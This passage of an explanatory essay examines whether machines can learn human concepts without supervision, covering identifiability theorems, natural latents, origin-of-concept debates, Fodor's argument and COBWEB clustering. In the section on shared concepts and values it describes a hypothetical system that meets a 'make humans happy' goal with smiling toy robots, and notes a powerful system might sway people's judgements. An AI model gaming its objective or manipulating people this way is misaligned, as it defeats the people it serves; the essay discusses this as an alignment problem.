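Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this reasoning to the neural networks of the time. Researchers hoped that such networks would learn "disentangled" representations, in which each internal variable corresponds to one factor in the world, such as width. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, whose joint probability density is a product:

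$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i).$$

For any such factors, infinitely many reversible transformations $f$ produce new factors with the same joint distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

Two Gaussian factors make this concrete. Let $z_1$ be a vessel's width and $z_2$ the size of its handle. Measure both from their averages, in standard deviations, and suppose that they are independent. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

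$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A vessel with $z = (1, 1)$, which is wider than average and has a larger handle, now has $u = (1.41, 0)$. An equally wide vessel with a small handle goes from $(1, -1)$ to $(0, -1.41)$. Each new factor has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, like the old ones. The covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is half the variance of $z_2$ minus half the variance of $z_1$, which is zero. Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent.

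Two imaginary programs generate photographs of vessels. One draws $z_1$ and $z_2$ at random and renders a vessel with that width and handle. The other draws $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, rotates them back to get $z_1$ and $z_2$, and renders the vessel in the same way. Each photograph is as likely under one program as under the other. A learner that sees only photographs can't tell which program made them, so if it finds the true factors of one program, it must be wrong about the other. If it learns $u_1$, its concept combines a wide body with a large handle, and people have no word for that combination.

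Width is still readable after the rotation because it equals the weighted sum $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which a linear probe would recover perfectly. The theorem therefore casts doubt on the claim that a model singles out a human concept without supervision, but not on the claim that the concept can be read from the model.

A change of factors can split a concept like "cup" even if it is a cluster of similar things rather than a factor like width. Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem for factors of any distribution, including clustered ones. Suppose half of all vessels are clearly narrow and half clearly wide, handles are likewise either small or large, and very few vessels fall in between. The vessels then form four clusters. Stretching each factor until it is Gaussian, rotating by 45 degrees and reversing the stretching produces four new clusters with the same statistics, but each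 contains half of one old cluster and half of another.

Such a learner would put some nearly identical photographs in different clusters. Most real learners wouldn't, because they tend to give similar pictures similar representations. That tendency is an inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't rule out learners that have one. Locatello and colleagues, who also trained more than 12,000 models to study the problem empirically, likewise write that the real world may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit, so the task need not be impossible in practice. But the bias has to suit both the model and the data, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose it.

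The theorem also covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others. Handle size and width in a real kitchen are not independent, so the theorem doesn't apply there. But a method that assumes independence would then be relying on a false assumption. According to the 2023 review, many popular networks also assume that the factors are Gaussian, in which case no rotation of them can be detected from the data.

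### Blur that the data do not settle

Unlabelled data may also fail to show whether a concept has a sharp boundary. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small numerical example, restated here with vessels. Suppose a learner can observe only whether a vessel has a handle, and half of the vessels do. The learner could explain this with two sharp concepts, one for vessels with handles and one for vessels without, each covering half of the vessels.

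It could also suppose that three quarters of all vessels are cups, two thirds of which have handles, and that the rest are bowls, which never have handles. Cups with handles then make up ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of all vessels, exactly as observed. But on this account a vessel without a handle is equally likely to be a cup or a bowl, whereas on the first account there was no uncertainty about any vessel.

Squires and Ravikumar describe the difference as one between uncertainty in measurement and variety in the world. A learner with richer observations could rule out many such alternatives, and Squires and Ravikumar prove that for some restricted families of models, the only ambiguity left is simple relabelling. Without such a restriction, the data don't determine whether the items in the middle are borderline cases or clear members of another kind. If a machine gives divided answers where people do, it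 may have learned this from the data, or its designers may have built it in.

### Change over time

Photographs in no particular order contain less information than video. To see how much difference this can make, let $z_1$ be the brightness of a kitchen, which changes slowly, and $z_2$ the position of a hand, which changes fast. Suppose that brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one frame earlier, and that the hand's position has a correlation of 0.1. If the two are independent of each other and Gaussian, the rotated factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are still independent within each frame. But between one frame and the next, their covariance is

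$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(u_1(t),\,u_2(t+1)\big) = \frac{0.1 - 0.9}{2} = -0.4.$$

A learner that looks for factors independent across time as well as within each frame will therefore reject the rotation. But if both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and the learner would again be unable to detect the rotation. So an early proof of this kind, from 2014, required every factor to have its own pattern of correlation over time. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* calls this condition unrealistic in many cases. Later proofs dropped the condition for factors that depend strongly enough on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian.

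Changes in how much the factors vary can help too. If the brightness varies more in the evening than in the morning, while the hand moves roughly as much at both times, the rotated factors will be correlated in one of the two periods. The proofs require enough such periods, with enough variety between them. The simpler proofs also assume that the learner knows when each period starts and ends, but later proofs cover learners that have to infer this.

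Information about time seems to require no supervision, since any video records it. The assumption that the causes are independent is more doubtful, since people tend to turn on the light before moving things around. Even under ideal conditions, the learner recovers less than a concept. It can recover width only up to a stretching of the scale, so it can rank vessels by width but can't tell where people stop saying "cup" and start saying "bowl". In the simplest models that rely on changing variability, it recovers only the square of each factor, so it can't distinguish very wide vessels from very narrow ones.

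### Prediction

Many current self-supervised systems learn by predicting their own representation of something they haven't yet seen, such as the next video frame, rather than its pixels. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) proves what such a system can recover. It divides the world into a signal $s$, which changes partly predictably and partly at random, and nuisance, such as camera noise, which affects only one observation. The two are hard to tell apart because neither can be predicted completely.

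Under their assumptions, and with Gaussian predictions, a fully trained representation $z$ satisfies

$$s = Az + b$$

for some fixed matrix $A$ and vector $b$. A linear probe can therefore read out each part of the signal exactly. But $A$ can be a rotation, and the theorem doesn't exclude the mixed factors that combine width and handle size. This is a proof of the weakest kind of discovery, readability. Mikulasch and Zenke also prove that a model can separate the individual factors if the amount of randomness in each depends on the context, which is a version of the changing variability described above.

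Mikulasch and Zenke's strongest assumption is that training reaches a perfect optimum at which the representation has lost no predictable information. They tested the theorem on short artificial sequences in which a network turned the signal and 15 nuisance variables into 100 observed numbers. With up to 20 signal variables, the two best training methods recovered at least 98% of the variation in the signal on average. A third method recovered only 44% with 20 variables, although in theory it too becomes exact with unlimited data. Recovery depended most on how predictable the signal was from its context.

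People also have concepts for things that are hard to predict. A learner that received one photograph of each throw of a die would have no reason to keep track of the number on top, because it can't be predicted from earlier photographs and doesn't help predict later ones. Under the theorem, that number would count as nuisance, even though it is the only thing in the photograph that matters to someone playing a game.

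### Several views of the same thing

A learner can also compare two observations that share a cause. Suppose two photographs show the same vessel in different light. The vessel's width is the same in both, but any mixture of width and lighting will differ, so a learner that looks for what stays constant will separate width from lighting.

Researchers have proved several versions of this since 2020, including one for different senses, such as sight and sound. Mikulasch and Zenke summarise these results and note that the proofs require the shared part to be exactly the same in both views. The proofs usually show that the shared part can be separated as a block from the part that varies. If both photographs also show the same handle, mixtures of width and handle size stay constant too, so comparing the photographs doesn't separate width from handle size.

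Whether this is learning without supervision depends on where the views come from. If two cameras photograph the same shelf, nobody has to decide what counts as the same. In practice, though, researchers often make the second view themselves by cropping, blurring or recolouring a photograph, because they believe these changes leave the object's identity intact. They are then deciding which differences the network should ignore, even though they give it no labels. If they decide that colour doesn't matter and train the network to treat recoloured photographs as equivalent, it will have trouble telling a lemon from a lime.

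### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) argue in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that children learn concepts by comparing different kinds of things, and that a machine can do the same with a mathematical guarantee. In their example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. By comparing pictures of the two classes, a learner can separate what is unique to each class from what belongs to the other. It doesn't need to assume that the concepts combine in any particular way, apart from technical conditions on smoothness and variety and a preference for models with few links between classes and concepts.

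To separate every concept that varies between classes, the learner needs what Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the others together have all the remaining concepts. Mugs with handles, jars with lids and beakers with spouts would satisfy this condition. If handles and lids always occurred in the same classes, the learner could not separate them, just as it could not separate handles from widths using the first four kitchen vessels. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry, so comparing breeds would not isolate either feature.

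The researchers tried their method on five collections of images. In pictures of clothing, it found variables that changed the length of a pullover's sleeves or the height of a boot's heel, and in pictures of pandas it found one for being black and white. These variables look like human concepts, but the researchers supplied the interpretations by varying each one and watching how the pictures changed. In pictures of faces, some concepts stayed mixed together.

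Zheng and colleagues call their data purely observational because nobody has to intervene on the concepts or specify how they combine. But each picture is labelled with the classes it belongs to, so the learner is given the label "pullover" before it discovers sleeve length. Once someone has supplied the classes, this is a good way to find the features that distinguish them.

The learner could try to supply the class labels itself by forming clusters and treating them as classes, but the proof assumes the true classes, so the guarantee would be only as good as the clusters. It could instead use the place where it saw each object. The 2023 review describes proofs in which any observed variable that changes the statistics in the right way can replace the class labels. Examples are the person a medical recording came from and the country in an international study. For a robot, "seen in the kitchen"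 and "seen in the garden" might work without any labels. The guarantee would then be about what differs between kitchens and gardens, and people have already sorted much of what is in both.

### Concepts that any learner must share

The results so far assume that true factors exist and concern whether a learner can find them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do not make this assumption. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. When she can, her concept can always be translated into Bob's terms.

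Both learners divide what they observe into at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theory depends on two conditions.

- A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the parts have to do with each other, so that they are independent once its value is known: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- It satisfies redundancy if each part on its own is enough to determine it: $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

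A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because a thermometer in any one region measures the temperature of the whole gas. It also mediates between well-separated regions because, once the temperature is known, knowing the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in another.

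The central theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. Suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal the value of $\Lambda'$. If $\Lambda'$ could still vary once $\Lambda$ was known, its value would be something that the two parts had in common beyond $\Lambda$. Mediation means that there is no such thing. In the notation of information theory,

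$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known, in bits, and $I$ is the information that the parts share once $\Lambda$ is known.

A natural latent is therefore enough to guarantee translation. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable mediates between the parts, because he wants to explain how the parts are related. Alice's natural latent is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it.

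The conditions are also necessary. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable. This counts as a mediator, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ provides no further information about it. He might equally use $X_2$. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds whichever mediator Bob uses, her variable must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is what redundancy means. Since her variable must also mediate, it must be a natural latent.

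If both learners have natural latents over the same parts, each learner's latent determines the other's, so the two are the same up to relabelling. This doesn't solve the problem of the rotated factors. If the width and handle size of a vessel were both visible from each of two camera angles, and were all that the angles had in common, the natural latent would be the pair of width and handle size. The rotated pair contains the same information and is just as natural. The theory can show that two learners must share certain information, but it doesn't determine how either one divides that information into concepts.

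Redundancy alone ensures that Bob's latent variable determines a single concept inside such a bundle. But the function that extracts the concept may be complicated, and Bob himself may never use it. The concept can then be read from Bob's model in principle, though perhaps not by a linear probe, and the theorem doesn't show that his model represents it as a separate concept.

Temperature and quantity of heat are a good test case because people took so long to separate them. You can measure a bath's temperature from a spoonful of its water, but not how much heat the bath holds. Temperature is therefore redundant across spoonfuls, unlike quantity of heat, and the theory gives a reason to expect temperature to translate easily between learners. Yet on Wiser and Carey's account, the Florentine experimenters did not distinguish the two, so a natural latent can exist without anyone having isolated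 it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners will tend to find natural latents. A natural latent is the most compact variable that explains how the parts are related, so it would suit a learner with limited capacity. Because every part reveals it, it would also suit a learner that cannot rely on any single input. They cite experiments in which different trained networks developed similar representations. This argument about what learners will do is plausible, but it is separate from the proof, which concerns only what can be translated.

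### How much blur the guarantee can bear

Real concepts rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell allow for that. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that the parts still share once the mediator is known, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing one part. Then the mediator determines the redundant variable to within

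$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits.

They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates perfectly. The more common side is nearly redundant, because both batches usually give the same answer. They disagree mainly when the coin is almost fair, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

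"Mostly lands heads" is a yes-or-no concept with a blurred edge, and the guarantee for it is a strong one. Other blurred concepts do much worse. Suppose that half of all items are cups, and that either half of a photograph shows whether the item is a cup with the same chance of error $p$ each time. The uncertainty left after seeing one half is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{red}} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

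A yes-or-no question of this kind has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so a bound of 1 bit or more guarantees nothing. The table assumes perfect mediation.

| Chance of error from one part | Redundancy error (bits) | Bound on the uncertainty left after translation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.76 |

The guarantee is already weak at 5% error. With 0.57 bits of uncertainty, Bob's variable could still give the wrong answer for up to 29% of items, compared with 50% for guessing. At 30% error, the theorem guarantees nothing. Wentworth and Lorell mention that one can halve the bound in the coin example by treating the two batches separately, since Carol computes the answer exactly from one of them. Even if the same were possible here, 0.88 bits out of 1 could remain uncertain at 30% error. These are worst cases, and two actual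 learners might agree much better than the theorem guarantees.

The bound also depends on how the errors are distributed. If a concept is clear for 90% of items and a toss-up for the other 10%, the overall error is still 5%, but the redundancy error is only 0.1 bits and the bound 0.2 bits. Many everyday categories may be closer to this case, since McCloskey and Glucksberg's students wavered mainly over items of intermediate typicality. The guarantee then depends on how common the borderline items are, even if the concept stays the same. If half of the vessels in a kitchen were toss-ups between cup and non-cup, the bound would reach 1 bit and the guarantee would disappear.

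The theorem also requires both learners to agree on what the parts are and to make the same predictions about them. A person and a machine will rarely meet this condition exactly. A person handles a cup, drinks from it and knows who else uses it, while a machine may have only photographs. If the two agree only about the photographs, the guarantee covers only concepts that the photographs reveal. It would not cover Barsalou's category of things to take out of a burning house, because a photo album's appearance does not show that it is hard to replace.

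Finally, a natural latent may not exist. An exact natural latent is a quantity that each part determines, and the parts must be independent once it is known. People talk about tall families, even though the heights of fathers and sons have no exact natural latent. The heights are correlated, but a father's height doesn't determine any feature of his son's height exactly.

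## Arguments about where human concepts come from

Theorems about unlabelled data describe what a learner could recover, but not why people have the concepts they have. Without knowing why, it is hard to predict which concepts a machine would learn on its own. People's concepts may come from the structure of the world, from human needs and bodies, or from the language of the people around them. A machine with a camera can observe the world, but it has human needs or contact with people only if someone provides them.

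### The world

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives the credit to the world. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims, which can serve as premises:

1. In most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away.
2. Many different kinds of learner come to use roughly the same summaries.
3. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

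If all three hold, a machine that learns alone should end up with human concepts.

A gear illustrates the first premise. It consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but it affects the rest of the gearbox only through its angle of rotation. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason for this. When balls bounce around in a closed box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until the positions are unpredictable, while the number of balls and their total energy stay the same.

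*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the second premise with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse could predict effects of the cat's position and direction, but not of the movements of single hairs. An animal with some other interest in the cat would need to track much the same things.

Even so, learners might divide the same information into different concepts. The hypothesis allows some to track a gear's speed of rotation $\omega$ and others its temperature $T$. But a learner could also track a mixture $a\omega + bT$, with infinitely many choices of $a$ and $b$. As Chan and colleagues explain, Wentworth therefore has to claim that most learners use a roughly discrete set of concepts. The rotated mixture of width and handle size posed the same problem, and noise doesn't solve it, because a mixture survives noise whenever the quantities in it do. Perhaps other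 objects give learners a reason to keep speed and temperature separate. The next gear responds only to speed and a thermometer only to temperature, so a learner that tracked the two separately could make simpler predictions. This makes it plausible that learners would use discrete concepts, but doesn't prove that they would.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that the world may contain more than one useful set of summaries. Machines would be sure to share our concepts only if there were just one such set, and the commenter thought that the existence of competing scientific schools counted against this. The fact that Chinese speakers mostly don't distinguish between "bottle" and "jar" also counts against it.

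### Needs and bodies

Kaj Sotala describes concepts as tools for getting rewards. A creature has to act well in situations it has never met, so it helps to treat situations alike when the same action pays off in them. Creatures with different needs should then form different concepts. Sotala borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from rewards, between the reward a situation gives and its value, which includes the rewards it leads to:

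$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V(s') \,\big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards. A situation that offers no reward but is one step from a reward of 5 has a value of 5 if there is no discount. Sotala expects creatures to group situations by value and by how easily one leads to another.

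His example is a program DeepMind built in 2015, which reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games. In its representation of Space Invaders, screens with similar values could lie close together even if they looked different, and similar-looking screens with different values lay apart. This is weak evidence about concepts in general, because DeepMind trained the network to estimate values, and a network that does this well will tend to arrange its representation this way.

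Sotala concedes that people also build models of their surroundings automatically, without reward. For example, children learn to distinguish the volume of a drink from its height. So people's needs may explain which concepts they refine, but not where all their concepts come from.

Sotala's account better explains how people revise concepts. When aircraft appeared, people had to decide whether pilots needed permission from every landowner they flew over. Sotala guesses that they reasoned from what they already valued. High flights did landowners no harm, and asking everyone would have made flying impractical. A machine that cared about neither property nor travel would have had no reason to revise the concept of land ownership in the same way.

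Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) presents a simpler case as a thought experiment. Two learners each control a six-by-six board and can turn any square black or white. They see the same board and have the same limited memory. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the central four-by-four block. Harwood expects the first learner to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "rim" and "middle".

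Wentworth replied in a comment that a failure to converge across different goals would refute his hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the learners acquire them. A narrower learner may use only some of the natural concepts. The board game doesn't reward general-purpose abilities. It also starts from a random pattern, so presumably no square carries information about any other and the board contains no regularities to discover. Learners can evidently get concepts from their goals when the world provides none, but the game doesn't show what happens when the two conflict. Wentworth's proviso also makes his hypothesis harder to refute, because unless researchers measure ability separately, they can always attribute a learner's failure to converge to a lack of ability.

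Bodies matter for similar reasons. Harwood notes that a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Wentworth answers that people can't see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts of both as their abilities grew, and another commenter mentions deafblind people, who learn other people's concepts through touch. However, scientists developed the concept of radio waves together over generations, and Helen Keller, who was deafblind, had a teacher. These cases suggest that an unusual body is not a great obstacle for a learner who has help from other people, which a machine learning alone does not have.

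### Language and other people

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "stage in the life of a rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and the pointing fits all three. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use this example to show that language alone doesn't determine what a speaker means.

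The claim that neither the world nor people's needs determine a single grouping can also serve as a premise in an argument for the social account. If the claim is true, but members of a community agree on most cases, they must get that agreement from each other. They hear how others use a word, and others correct them. A machine that learned alone might form sensible groups, but they would match the community's groups only by luck. Rane and colleagues add that adults keep adjusting to each other. If one person is thinking of a red apple and another of a green one, a short conversation resolves the difference.

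But a child faces the same puzzle as the linguist and solves it quickly. Chan and colleagues observe that people often learn a concept from one or two examples. Two examples can't rule out that the word means "undetached rabbit parts", so the child must favour whole rabbits before hearing the word. Language then selects among groupings the child already finds natural, which would also explain why speakers of different languages sort containers similarly but name them differently.

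Language and convention matter more for some concepts than for others. Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn, which is only a piece of wood until people adopt the rules of chess. A machine would have no reason to form that concept without the game. Del Rivo expects a machine that can reliably pick out dogs or chairs to keep using much the same features as people do, even as it becomes more capable. He expects its theoretical concepts to diverge from people's, because people themselves keep replacing theirs. They have changed much of their physics since ancient Greece while keeping nearly the same concept of a dog.

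### Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

These accounts assume that experience can give a learner new concepts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied this for nearly every concept that a single word expresses. His argument, as it stood in 1981, runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that it already has.
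3. It can therefore learn only concepts that it can build from those.
4. Most word-sized concepts, such as "carburettor", have no definition in simpler concepts.
5. People therefore don't learn them.

Fodor allowed that experience might trigger a concept that was already latent. In 2008, he went further and argued that people can't learn even definable concepts. To test whether a word means "green or triangular", someone must already be able to think of things as green or triangular. The argument also applies to neural networks, since training can only reach settings that were possible from the start.

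Some critics simply rejected the conclusion. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution couldn't have prepared people for every future culture. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. *The end of radical concept nativism*, by Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi, tries to identify the mistake. A letter on a screen is made of bits rather than simpler letters. Similarly, the concept "carburettor" could consist of simple computations that are not themselves concepts, so a learner could construct it even if it has no definition in words.

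Rule and Piantadosi also argue that learning can make new thoughts possible. Suppose a mind can combine only five elements at a time. It can't express a concept that needs six, but it can if it first learns to store two groups of three as single units.

They answer the 2008 version with their graded measure of possession:

$$\text{possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

$T(c)$ is the information needed to specify the concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is the part that the learner still has to take from its environment. They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. A word processor with one unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only the right order from its user, which is $\log_2 19!$, or about 57 bits. With a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, the user must supply about 52,000 bits, and the program already has 91% of the text. (Rule and Piantadosi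 give 36,316 bits and 94%, apparently because they used the natural logarithm.)

Fodor could reply that selecting a concept is not the same as acquiring one, but selection is the practical problem for machines. A network may be able to represent "cup" along with countless other groupings, so it needs information that singles out "cup". That information could come from regularities in the world, rewards, other people or the network's design. Fodor's argument is a reminder that the design always contributes something, but the design can also make learning harder. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people's everyday assumptions about space and time make relativity harder to learn than its content alone would make it, and a machine's biases might similarly make human concepts harder to learn.

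### Shared concepts and shared values

Some AI safety researchers care about this debate because people value things like trees and other people, rather than arrangements of atoms. An instruction to protect people is useless to a machine that has no concept of a person. Rane and colleagues argue that humans and AI systems must therefore share concepts before anyone can try to give them shared values. They give the example of an adult and a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The two may struggle to agree on a fair way to divide the juice because the child lacks the concept of volume.

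The example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. The adult could pour two equal amounts and let the child choose a glass. The child would take the tall one, and both would be satisfied without sharing the concept. People can sometimes find a procedure that avoids the disputed concept, but not for every instruction they might give a machine. Shared concepts aren't enough either, since two chess players can understand the board in the same way and want opposite outcomes.

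Stuart Armstrong argues in *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* that a sufficiently powerful system could also make human categories harder to separate by filling the gaps between them. Categories such as "bird" correspond to clusters of similar things, and the gaps between clusters make boundaries easy to draw. Armstrong imagines genetic engineers creating "panguens", a range of animals that waddle, swim and live in the cold. Most are mammals, but all can breed with penguins. Penguins would then fit better among the panguens than among the birds, even though penguins themselves had not changed.

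Suppose a system has the task of making humans happy, and its designers define humans as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails, and happiness as smiling with raised levels of certain hormones. These definitions work tolerably well for the things that exist today, but the system could satisfy them by making toy robots with painted smiles and hormones around their processors. So even if the things that exist now fall into clear kinds, a machine that has learned those kinds may not know how to extend them to things that don't yet exist.

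One commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested defining kinds by their origin, since no system can change the past. By this definition, penguins are birds because they descend from birds. Another replied that this works for birds because evolution produced them without a machine's involvement. But if "human" only means something whose existence depends on earlier humans, a machine could satisfy the definition by making tiny smiling faces modelled on people. Armstrong would rather start from the actual set of humans and have the machine extend it as people would, with caution in cases that have only some of the usual features. The machine would then have to know how people would extend the set.

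### Predicting usage without sharing the concept

A machine may not need to share human concepts if it can predict how people use them. In a discussion below his essay, Sotala suggests training a system on a large collection of human moral judgements, so that it has to form whatever concepts predict them. Prediction could also produce shared categories in Harwood's board game. A commenter on his essay points out that if both learners play on the same board, the one that cares about halves must learn about the rim and the middle to predict the other's moves.

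Predicting how people use a concept would probably be enough for conversation about ordinary cases, but predicting everything people do with it is a demanding standard. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to label snow as "wolf", a mistake that photographs of wolves on grass would reveal. If a system also predicted where people disagree, how they judge new cases and when they later change their minds, it would be very hard to distinguish from one that shared the concept. Quine's doubts about what the system meant would also apply to other people.

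Such a system could still make its own decisions without using the concept. The learner whose goal is based on halves may locate the rim exactly and still colour by halves. Someone would have to connect the system's predictions to its goals. When a commenter raised a version of this problem, Sotala replied that he hadn't really thought about that part. Armstrong's new cases are also a problem, because nobody has yet said what a panguen is. The system would have to predict what people would say, and a powerful system might be able to influence their answer.

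Successful prediction also would not show that a machine had discovered the concept from raw experience, because the machine would have learned from records of people's usage.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Experiments could vary the learner's goals, its language and the objects it encounters while keeping everything else the same. The accounts, in their pure forms, predict different results.

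| Experiment | If the world supplies concepts | If needs and bodies do | If language and other people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable learners have different goals in the same world and hear no words | Their concepts largely agree | Their concepts follow their goals | Their concepts match a community's lines only by chance |
| Learners have the same goals but hear different languages | They form the same kinds and learn different names | They form the same kinds unless the words help them reach their goals | Their boundaries follow the language they hear |
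| New vessels fill the gap between cups and bowls | The boundary blurs or moves | The boundary stays where it is useful | The boundary stays until the community moves it |

Comparisons of learners with different goals should vary the goals by degrees. Harwood reports a suggestion by Alex Altair that small differences in goals might change a learner's concepts only slightly, and that large changes in concepts might require exponentially different goals. If so, most of a learner's concepts would come from the world, though a sufficiently strange goal could still lead to different ones.

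Wentworth proposes simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating which information about one part matters to distant parts, and checking whether people recognise the result as familiar concepts. Here too, researchers should record the human categories first. Testing a network trained only on photographs can't show which account is right, however closely its concepts match people's, because human needs and nouns have already influenced what people photograph.

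## Simulated learners that revise their categories

Programs that revise their categories as new items arrive date from the 1980s. We can work through the simplest of them by hand to see exactly when and why a category splits.

### A tree that rearranges itself

*Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987) described COBWEB, a program that sorts items into a tree of categories without being given any category labels. The root of the tree covers all the items, the branches cover narrower categories, and the leaves are single items. For each category, the program counts the members and how many have each feature, so a category is a table of probabilities rather than a definition.

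COBWEB takes one item at a time. Starting at the root, it considers four changes to the categories on the level below:

1. Insertion puts the item into the existing category that suits it best.
2. Creation starts a new category for the item.
3. Merging combines the two best-suited categories into one.
4. Splitting removes the best-suited category and moves its subcategories up a level.

The program makes whichever change gives the highest category utility, then repeats the process further down the tree until it reaches a leaf. The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter devised this measure in 1985 to predict which categories people find most natural, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". For categories $C_1, \dots, C_n$ on one level, it is

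$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(C_k)\Big[\sum_i\sum_j P(A_i = V_{ij} \mid C_k)^2 - \sum_i\sum_j P(A_i = V_{ij})^2\Big].$$

$P(C_k)$ is the share of items in category $k$, and $A_i = V_{ij}$ means that feature $i$ has its $j$-th value, for example that a vessel has a handle. The squares give the chance of guessing a feature correctly by guessing each value as often as it occurs. If 60% of vessels have handles, someone who guesses "handle" 60% of the time and "no handle" otherwise will be right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Category utility is the average number of extra features that such a guesser gets right from knowing an item's category, divided by the number of categories. Without the division, giving every distinct item its own category would score highest.

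The first calculation uses the two cups and two bowls. Without knowing the category, a guesser gets half of the handles and half of the widths right, an average of one feature per vessel. Knowing whether the vessel is a cup or a bowl lets the guesser get both right. The gain is 1, and dividing it by the two categories gives a utility of 0.50.

When the soup bowl with a handle arrives, three of the five vessels have handles and three are wide, so uninformed guessing gets 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 features right. If the soup bowl joins the cups, the bowls remain fully predictable. For the three vessels in the cup category, the guesser always gets the handle right but gets the width right only 5/9 of the time. The utility is

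$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{14}{9} + \frac{2}{5}\times 2 - 1.04\right) \approx 0.347.$$

Putting the soup bowl with the bowls gives the same result. Giving it its own category would make every feature predictable, but the gain of 0.96 is divided by three, which gives 0.320. Merging the cups with the bowls gives zero, and splitting up the cups gives at most 0.253. The soup bowl therefore joins an existing category, and the programmer's tie-breaking rule determines which one.

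Suppose the first soup bowl joins the cups and a second, identical bowl then arrives. If the program keeps identical vessels together, the cup category now has two subcategories, one for ordinary cups and one for the first soup bowl. The options are as follows.

| Change | Top-level categories that result | Category utility |
|---|---|---|
| Insert with the cups | Cups and both soup bowls; ordinary bowls | 0.278 |
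| Insert with the bowls | Cups and one soup bowl; ordinary bowls and one soup bowl | 0.222 |
| Create a category | Cups and one soup bowl; ordinary bowls; one soup bowl | 0.222 |
| Merge | Everything together | 0 |
| Split the cup category and insert with the first soup bowl | Cups; soup bowls; ordinary bowls | 0.296 |

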